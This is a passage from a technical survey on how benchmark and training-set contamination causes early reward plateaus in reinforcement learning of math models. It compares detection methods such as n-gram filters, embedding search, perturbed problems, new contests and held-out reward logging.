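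The comparison with always-solved problems has a related weakness. Those problems are easier for the model, so it should still solve them after almost any damage, while borderline problems should be the first it fails. The difference between the two sets of layers is also smaller than it appears in the table, because one set has three layers and the other has two. Restoring layers 18 to 20 lowered the MATH-500 score by 4 points per layer, and restoring layers 21 and 22 lowered it by 3. On MinervaMath, the drops were 5.3 and 5 points per layer.

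The results on LiveMathBench, the uncontaminated control, are also mixed. When the researchers sorted its problems in the same way, the "leaked" group stayed at 70% whatever they restored, which fits their account. But the always-solved group was more sensitive there, so these layers seem to matter for some new problems too. The researchers attribute the reversal to differences between the two groups of problems.

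### A gate for suspicious answers

In a final experiment, the researchers tried to block recall only where they suspected it. They trained a simple classifier on the activity in layer 19 to recognise "leaked" problems, and set its threshold to flag about 1% of control problems. When it flagged a problem, they halved the activity of 50 neurons in that layer while the model answered.

| Problems | Flagged | Accuracy before | Accuracy with the gate |
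|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, labelled leaked | 79 of 128 | 100% | 85.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 30% | 30% |
| LiveMathBench | 0 of 100 | 21% | 21% |
| OmniMATH, a sample with rule-checked answers | 3 of 100 | 36% | 35% |

The contrast between 79 of 128 and none of 130 is far too large to be chance, so the model does process the suspected problems differently from the new ones, but the difference may not be recall. MATH problems have their own style and are easier than the new competition problems, and a classifier could respond to either. Checking how often the classifier flags MATH-500 problems that the model got right both times, or wrong both times, would help to tell these explanations apart.

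The intervention gives a more conservative estimate of recall than the gate does. It made only 19 of the 128 correct answers wrong, so at least 60 of the 79 flagged answers stayed correct. Either the model didn't depend on the targeted neurons for most of its gains, or it could retrieve the same stored answers in other ways.

The evidence also comes from a single model family. Llama and OLMo showed no comparable pattern, as the researchers expected of models without leaked problems. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, did show it. Restoring its layers 18 to 20 cut accuracy on 38 "leaked" problems from 39.5% to 2.6%. Qwen3-8B matched on only some measurements. Copying its trained activity into the base model layer by layer produced no peak in the middle layers, although Qwen3 models can also complete many MATH-500 problems from their openings.

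A better experiment would identify leaked problems by an independent sign, such as exact completion in a partial-prompt test, and compare them with equally difficult problems that the model can't complete. It would also restore other groups of three layers to see whether layers 18 to 20 are special. It would use a model trained with correct rewards, because these results come from spurious rewards and aren't direct evidence of why an ordinary reward curve levels off.

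### Diagnosing an early plateau

Suppose a developer trains a base model on 10,000 competition problems. The average reward climbs from 0.45 to 0.94 in 60 steps and stays there, while the score on a recent exam rises only from 18% to 20%. The cause could be recall from pretraining, problems that were too easy, memorisation during the run, or a faulty checker.

A faulty checker is the quickest cause to rule out. The developer takes 200 rewarded answers and grades them again, with a second program and by hand. If five are wrong, the checker isn't causing the plateau, but if 80 are wrong, it probably is.

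Wrong reference answers need a separate check, because a checker that works correctly will still reward answers that match them. Rahman and colleagues' runs with false references showed that a high reward doesn't mean the references are correct. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compares a weak model with a strong one to find wrong references. A problem is suspect if the strong model always fails it, or if the weak model consistently matches a reference answer that the strong model doesn't reach. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a similar filter.

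Next the developer draws 500 training problems and finds 500 new ones with similar topics, difficulty and types of answer. Both the base model and the trained model answer all 1,000 without writing out any working. If the base model gets 30% of the training problems right and 8% of the new ones, it very likely stored some of the answers before reinforcement learning began. If the base model gets 9% and 8%, but the trained model gets 35% and 9%, the model learned those answers during the run.

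If results are equal at both stages, the most likely explanation is that the problems are easy, but the model could still be reciting whole solutions that it can't shorten to a bare answer. Testing it on altered versions of the training problems, with full working, helps to distinguish these explanations. A model that has learned the method should do about as well when the numbers change.

| Cause of the plateau | Rewarded answers, graded again | Base model, without working | Trained model, without working | Altered problems, with working |
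|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall from pretraining | Correct | Better on training problems than on new ones | Still better on training problems | Accuracy drops, even for the base model |
| Easy problems | Correct | Similar on both | Similar on both | Accuracy holds |
| Memorisation during training | Match the reference, even where it is wrong | Similar on both | Better on training problems | Accuracy drops only for the trained model |
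| Faulty checker | Often wrong | Similar on both | Similar on both | Reward stays high, true accuracy is low |

Changing the size of the training set can also help distinguish recall from pretraining and memorisation during reinforcement learning. Memorising eight problems takes far fewer steps than memorising thousands, and Rahman and colleagues found that their Llama models needed at least 512 problems to improve meaningfully on outside tests. If adding more problems of the same kind delays the plateau considerably, memorisation during training is a good explanation. A plateau caused by pretraining should move much less if the added problems also leaked into the pretraining data.

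Solutions whose reasoning doesn't support the final answer also point to a stored number, but they don't reveal when the model stored it.

Even a clear finding of recall doesn't prove that recall caused the plateau. To show that, the developer has to repeat the run twice, each time with some problems removed. The first new run leaves out the problems that the base model appears to recall. The second leaves out an equal number that it doesn't appear to recall but that have the same starting pass rates. If the first run levels off later than the second and improves more on the recent exam, recall was limiting the original run. If both change by the same amount, the original run levelled off because the model already solved too many of its problems, whether or not it recalled them.

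## How are leaked problems filtered out or replaced, and what slips through?

A developer who wants to rule out recall can remove leaked problems before reinforcement learning starts, or replace them with problems the model can't have seen. Most filters miss reworded copies. Most also compare training problems only with a benchmark, which protects the final test score but doesn't prevent recall during training. Altered or newly written problems remove the need to search for leaks, but if a model scores lower on them, the reason may be that they are harder, not that the model had recalled the originals.

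### One problem and its reworded copy

One GSM8K test problem begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day." Janet eats three eggs, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18 a day. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) uses this problem to show how easily a copy escapes detection. The rephrased version begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day" and keeps every number, so the answer is still 18.

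The usual filter looks for shared n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. One rule in *Olmo 3* flags a match if at least half of a test problem's eight-word runs also occur in a training text. Janet's problem has 52 words, and so 45 such runs. The rule would catch an exact copy, but the reworded version has none of these runs because the two versions never share more than four words in a row. Even light editing can get past this rule. Each changed word breaks up to eight runs, so replacing three well-spaced words with synonyms would leave only 21 of the 45, or 47%. Matching shorter runs doesn't help much. The reworded problem shares only 5 of the original's 48 distinct three-word runs, and a cutoff low enough to catch it would also flag many unrelated problems.

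Embedding search compares meanings instead of words. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The two versions of Janet's problem should have similar embeddings, but so should other problems about selling eggs, and the developer has to choose a similarity cutoff that separates them. Yang and colleagues found that no single cutoff worked for every subject.

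They therefore added a strong language model, which judges whether each of the few closest candidates from an embedding search is the same problem. They compared the methods on 200 pairs of exam questions, half of them true copies and half random pairs. The table gives F1 scores for abstract algebra. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged pairs that are true copies) and recall (the share of true copies that the filter flags).

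| Filter | Exact copy | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-word runs | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, mainly English | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Embeddings, multilingual | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Embeddings plus a judge | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The judge was the only method that worked on all three subjects tested. The multilingual embeddings scored 0.11 on reworded US history questions. But random pairs are easy to reject, so the test doesn't show how well a judge handles questions that are similar but not the same.

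In GSM8K, a test problem about Emil's family closely resembles a training problem about Diane's. Both use the same method but with different numbers, and the answers are 50 and 47, respectively. Yang and colleagues leave open whether such a pair counts as contamination. For premature saturation, it matters whether a model has stored the answer or learned the method. A model that has stored only Diane's answer gets no reward on Emil's problem, while one that has learned the method may solve both.

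Training on reworded test problems can raise a model's score nearly as much as training on exact copies. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on reworded GSM8K test problems, its score on the originals rose from 28.7% to 95.3%, compared with 100% after training on the originals. Schaeffer and colleagues' much smaller models, however, had memorised exact copies and failed on reworded ones. The Llama experiment used concentrated training on copies of the whole test, so it doesn't show how a few paraphrases in a huge corpus would affect scores.

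### Reworded copies in recent training data

Because the Allen Institute for AI publishes Olmo 3's training data, outsiders can search it for such copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) computed embeddings for a 1% sample of the pretraining text and for all the data used to train the Instruct model. They then had a language model judge the closest matches to each problem in two programming benchmarks, and found a duplicate in content for every problem in MBPP and for 76% of a set from the contest site CodeForces.

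Next they ran several published filters on these duplicates. The best filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9%. On MBPP, the combined filters removed only 0.6%.

However, the definition of a duplicate is broad. It includes training examples that pose a more general task or supply the key idea for the test problem. Word-matching filters were not designed to catch these, so the low removal rates partly reflect the definition. The study may also have undercounted duplicates, because the judge missed some that the researchers had identified by hand and the search covered little of the pretraining text.

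Spiesberger and colleagues didn't search for mathematics problems, so the older figures from Yang's team are more relevant here. Yang's team found reworded versions of 79 MATH test problems, or 1.6%, in MATH's own training set. For example, both the training and test sets ask how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, in slightly different words. In MathInstruct, a larger training set that draws on MATH, the team found versions of 769 test problems, or 15.4%.

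Newer tools can search very large corpora for inexact matches. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) lists 36 benchmark questions that only its inexact search flagged and reports a manual check of each. They include questions on electric circuits and genetic disease, so they too provide little evidence about competition mathematics.

Exact copies can also slip through. Spiesberger's team found at least 49.5% of the test problems from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct. Any n-gram filter should catch an exact copy, so the developers probably misapplied theirs, and they have since corrected the mistake. The error did not involve RL-Zero, the version of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

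### What each filter protects

A filter checks one set of problems against one body of text, and that choice determines what it can protect.

| Problems checked | Text searched | Example | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Pretraining corpus | Alibaba's filter for Qwen2.5-Math | The test score |
| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning set | DeepMath-103K | The test score |
| Reinforcement learning set | Pretraining corpus | Olmo 3 RL-Zero | The training reward |

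Only the last comparison addresses saturation through recall.

*DeepMath-103K* describes a careful filter of the second kind. Its developers, from Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, began with 2.87 million questions, mainly from the forum Math StackExchange and from NuminaMath. For each question, they retrieved the five most similar problems from 14 groups of benchmarks, used Llama-3.3-70B to check whether any was identical or a paraphrase, and dropped the question if so. They then kept only difficult questions whose answers agreed across three solutions by DeepSeek's R1 model, and added about 8,000 problems from another training set.

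Before filtering, 90% of the AIME 2024 problems and 76.6% of MATH-500 had matches in the pool. These rates may overstate leakage, because some of the published matches are only related problems. In one, a forum user asks how many routes cross a 20-by-20 grid, while the AIME problem asks for paths across an 8-by-8 grid that change direction exactly four times, so the answer to the first doesn't help with the second. Flagging too many questions does little harm in a pool of millions, but it makes the flagged share a poor measure of leakage.

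The developers also report that 82,810 of their problems appear in none of the other reinforcement learning sets they compared. But a base model's pretraining corpus could easily include the original discussions, because Math StackExchange is a public website. Training on DeepMath-103K raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 23.0 points on AIME 2024 and by 19.1 on AIME 2025. The second gain is somewhat reassuring because AIME 2025 is newer than the model, so the model couldn't have memorized its problems.

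### How the developers of Olmo 3 cleaned their training problems

For RL-Zero, the developers of Olmo 3 prepared the mathematics problems in five steps:

1. They collected problems from four public sets: DAPO-Math, Klear-Reasoner Math, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Omega.
2. They removed duplicates and non-English problems from DAPO-Math.
3. They grouped the questions in the other three sets by meaning and kept one from each group.
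4. They removed problems that overlapped with the evaluation sets or with the pretraining data.
5. They removed problems that the base model solved in all eight attempts, which left 13,314.

Only the fourth step concerns recall from pretraining. It applies the rule about eight-word runs, but to reduce false alarms it ignores stock phrases and, in mathematics, runs that consist mostly of single characters, which are usually symbols. The second exception makes formula-heavy problems, such as the one about $2^{24}$, harder to match.

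A reworded copy of a training problem would pass the filter, as the reworded version of Janet's problem does, so *Olmo 3* overstates this step by presenting it as a guarantee that leakage doesn't confound the results. When Spiesberger's team ran Olmo 3's filtering procedure on their programming duplicates, it removed 5.8% of those for CodeForces and 0.1% of those for MBPP. The description of the cleaning steps also omits how many problems the pretraining check removed, so readers can't tell how much overlap there was. The developers' experiment with random rewards doesn't show this either, because it tested only the evaluation problems for leaks.

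The same developers built a more tolerant tool, decon, to keep evaluation problems out of the base model's training text. It starts from one matching run and extends the match in both directions, allowing for some edits. It then weights the overlap so that rare runs count for more. If $U_e$ is the set of distinct runs in the evaluation problem and $U_t$ is the set in the matching stretch of training text, the overlap is

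$$O = \frac{\sum_{x \in U_t \cap U_e} \mathrm{idf}(x)}{\sum_{y \in U_e} \mathrm{idf}(y)}$$

where $\mathrm{idf}(x)$ is larger for runs that occur in fewer documents. In Janet's problem, a run about muffins would probably count for more than one like "how much in dollars". The tool keeps an index of the small set of problems in memory and reads through the large corpus once. Nothing in this design requires the small set to be a benchmark, so a developer could load 13,314 training problems instead.

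Searching a whole corpus by meaning takes more computation but is feasible. Spiesberger's team computed embeddings for 260 gigabytes of text, mostly the 1% pretraining sample, in about two days on eight H100 processors, or 384 processor-hours. Embedding a full corpus would take roughly 100 times as long, about 38,000 processor-hours. Excluding the judge's work, that is less than 3% of the 1.4 million processor-hours it took to train the main 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, based on its developers' figures of 1,024 processors for 56 days.

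Developers who start from a Qwen model cannot search its pretraining corpus, so they must rely on partial-prompt tests or on asking the base model for answers with no working. These tests can also catch a reworded leak if the model learned the answer from it. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* recommends using contaminated benchmarks to probe for memorisation rather than as evidence of reasoning, and developers could keep the flagged training problems for the same purpose.

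### Changing the problems instead

Rewording a leaked problem is the smallest change a developer can make, and it leaves the answer the same. A model can therefore still earn the reward by recalling the memorised answer, as the Llama 2 experiment suggests. Changing the numbers is safer because it makes the memorised answer wrong. A larger change to the problem's conditions can make the memorised method fail too.

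Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared the last two kinds of change in *MATH-Perturb*. They took 279 of the hardest MATH problems and had 12 annotators with strong mathematical backgrounds write two versions of each, changing the answer but as little of the text as possible. One version, usually with new numbers, can be solved with the original method, while the other requires a different and harder method.

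In one original problem, three of ten people sitting around a table are chosen at random to give a presentation, and the solver must find the probability that the three were sitting together. Ten of the 120 possible trios are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the harder version, the three present in a set order, and the first and third presenters must each have been sitting next to the second. Only 20 of the 720 ordered trios qualify, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this version right in 10 of 20 attempts, and in some of the wrong ones it reduced the problem to the original and answered 1/12.

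| Model | Original | Changed, same method | Changed, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.6% | 27.6% | 11.8% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

Most of the 18 models in the study lost little when the method stayed the same. Huang and colleagues report that earlier models' scores fell by 58% to 80% of their original value on Functional-MATH, a 2024 set that turns MATH problems into templates with variable numbers. They take the smaller losses in their own study as a sign of progress.

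Every model did much worse when the required method changed. Huang's team read 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorisation. By memorisation they mostly mean that the model used a familiar method, or assumed the original conditions, without checking whether they still applied. This differs from recalling an answer, because a model could do it without having seen the particular problem.

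### Separating difficulty from recall

A fall in score on altered problems is evidence of recall only if the new problems are no harder. One way to check is to give both versions to a control model that is about equally good at the originals but has less reason to recall them. If $a$ is accuracy, the part of the fall that recall could explain is

$$(a_{\text{old}} - a_{\text{new}})_{\text{suspect}} - (a_{\text{old}} - a_{\text{new}})_{\text{control}}$$

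MetaMath-13B is a useful test case because its developers are known to have trained it on rewritten versions of GSM8K and MATH training problems. Of the 279 original problems that Huang's team used, 164 come from MATH's training set. MetaMath solved 32% of these but only 7% of the changed versions that need the same method. Gemma-2-9B, a general-purpose model from Google, scored 28% on the same originals and 30% on the changed versions. The changed problems were evidently not harder for a comparable model, so around 27 points of MetaMath's score on the originals look like recall (its 25-point fall plus Gemma's 2-point gain).

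The other 115 problems, from MATH's test half, provide a second control. MetaMath's score on these rose from 5% to 8%. Using that rise as the baseline gives an estimate of about 28 points, almost the same as before.

The same comparison gives a less certain result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its score fell from 45% to 35% on problems from the training half and rose from 24% to 26% on those from the test half, a difference of about 11 points between the two changes. Part of that difference could be due to chance because the groups are small. Even so, a model that shows few signs of recalling MATH's test problems may still have seen the training problems.

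Comparing a model's score drop on leaked problems with its drop on control problems understates recall if the controls have leaked too. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's score fell by 9 points on the training half and 4 on the test half, a difference of only 5 points. But its base model could complete many MATH test problems from their openings, so the test half isn't a clean control and the true effect may be larger.

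When problems were changed to require a new method, o1-mini's score fell 15 points on those from the training half and 17 on those from the test half. These similar drops do not suggest that it relied on having seen the training half. Greater difficulty and misapplied methods explain the drops better.

The result can also depend on the choice of control model. *Olmo 3* reports that Qwen3-32B scored 9.9 points lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, whose developers filtered out evaluation problems, scored 2.5 points lower. Using it as the control leaves 7.4 points that recall might explain, or about two problems on a 30-problem exam. K2-V2, another model with public training data, scored 8.1 points lower, so using it instead leaves 1.8 points, or about half a problem.

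Judging difficulty by human success rates removes the need to know what a control model has seen, but people and models don't always find the same problems hard. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, notes that the 2025 Kangaroo contest for middle-school students is much easier for people than AIME. Yet GPT-5.5 scored 94.9% on the Kangaroo problems, which require reading pictures, and 97% on AIME 2026.

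### New contests and the ceiling

Researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT run MathArena, which tests models on contests soon after they take place. In May 2025 the best model averaged 45% across its benchmarks. A year later GPT-5.5 averaged 84% and scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and the February 2026 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament.

Scores like these show that strong models don't need leaked answers to do well on competition mathematics. They also leave almost no room to measure the effect of leaks, because a model that scores 97% on a new exam can score at most 3 points higher on an old one, however many of the old problems it has memorised. Similarly, o1-mini's score had not dropped when the MATH problems were changed but the solution method stayed the same. *Beyond Benchmarks* concludes that AIME and similar contests are now mainly useful for testing smaller models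 and comparing training methods. Most experiments on premature saturation use small models, so new contests are still useful for those experiments.

To make a harder test, called Apex, MathArena's team collected contest problems from 2025 and kept the 12 that no model they tried could solve that August. By May 2026 the best score was 80%. Choosing problems that current models fail exaggerates later progress somewhat, because a model may fail a problem by bad luck and solve it the next time. The problems had also been public for at least nine months by then, so leakage could account for part of the rise.

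Research papers provide a steadier supply of new problems. For ArXivMath, a language model drafts questions with definite answers from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers, checks that earlier work doesn't already give the answer, and passes them to a human reviewer. GPT-5.5 answered 74% of the 103 questions drawn from papers of January to April 2026. MathArena's team doesn't let models search the web during this test, since the answers are in the papers. A question is no longer fresh once its paper enters a training corpus, but the team keeps adding questions from new papers.

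### Problems from a generator

A program can generate as many new problems as a developer wants and compute their answers. Wu and colleagues' RandomCalculation does this for arithmetic. A model can't have memorized the answers, but it can learn patterns in the problems the generator produces.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured this with MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that a language model wrote around computer-generated chains of clues. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on half of the mysteries, with worked solutions. Its accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on that half and to 87.3% on the half it hadn't seen, so the gain didn't depend on having seen the individual problems. On TrueDetective, a different collection of mysteries used as a control, its score stayed at about 28%. That is close to guessing, so a small improvement might have gone undetected.

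On MBPP's programming problems, by contrast, training on exact copies of half the problems raised accuracy by 16.6 points on that half and by only 2.4 on the other. Most of the gain was specific to the problems used in training, which is consistent with recall.

If a developer trains a model on generated problems, the reward could level off early because the model has learned one narrow type of problem, even though nothing leaked. The model would also do well on a test from the same generator, so to detect this the developer also needs a test from another source.

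Generated problems, such as ZebraLogic's puzzles, can leak like any others once someone publishes them as a fixed set. A generator protects against recall only if the developer uses it to make new problems for each model.

### Logging fresh problems during training

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting every target benchmark alongside a related control benchmark on which the model scores well above chance. The same idea works during reinforcement learning. The developer prepares fresh problems that match the training problems in topic, difficulty and type of answer, and regularly records the model's reward on them without using them for updates. The prompt, sampling temperature and checker have to be the same as in training.

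The curves are more informative with a third set, which the developer draws at random from the training problems and holds out before the run starts. If the training set leaked into the pretraining data, the held-out problems did too, but the model never earns reward on them. The table gives invented rewards for a run that has levelled off at 0.94.

| Cause of the plateau | Training problems | Held-out problems | Fresh problems |
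|---|---|---|---|
| Recall from pretraining | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Memorisation during the run | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Easy problems | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The comparison between training and held-out problems is reliable because the problems were assigned to the two groups at random. The comparison with fresh problems is reliable only if the fresh problems are as hard as the others, so the developer should first test a control model on both sets. A faulty checker could raise all three curves together, so the developer would have to rule that out separately.

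The curves are most useful early in the run. A prompt template can initially keep the model from reproducing memorised answers, so the held-out and fresh curves may start at similar levels. If the model had memorised the leaked answers, the held-out curve should rise above the fresh one as the model learns the format. A single measurement before training could miss this.

The extra testing takes little compute. With one answer to each of 500 problems, the standard error of a set's average reward is at most 0.022, which is precise enough to detect the gaps in the table. Olmo 3's RL-Zero runs use 32 problems per step with eight answers each, or 12,800 answers every 50 steps. Testing two sets of 500 at that interval would increase the number of answers by about 8%. Writing the fresh problems takes the most work, and the developer has to keep them private because a published set could end up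 in the next base model's pretraining data.
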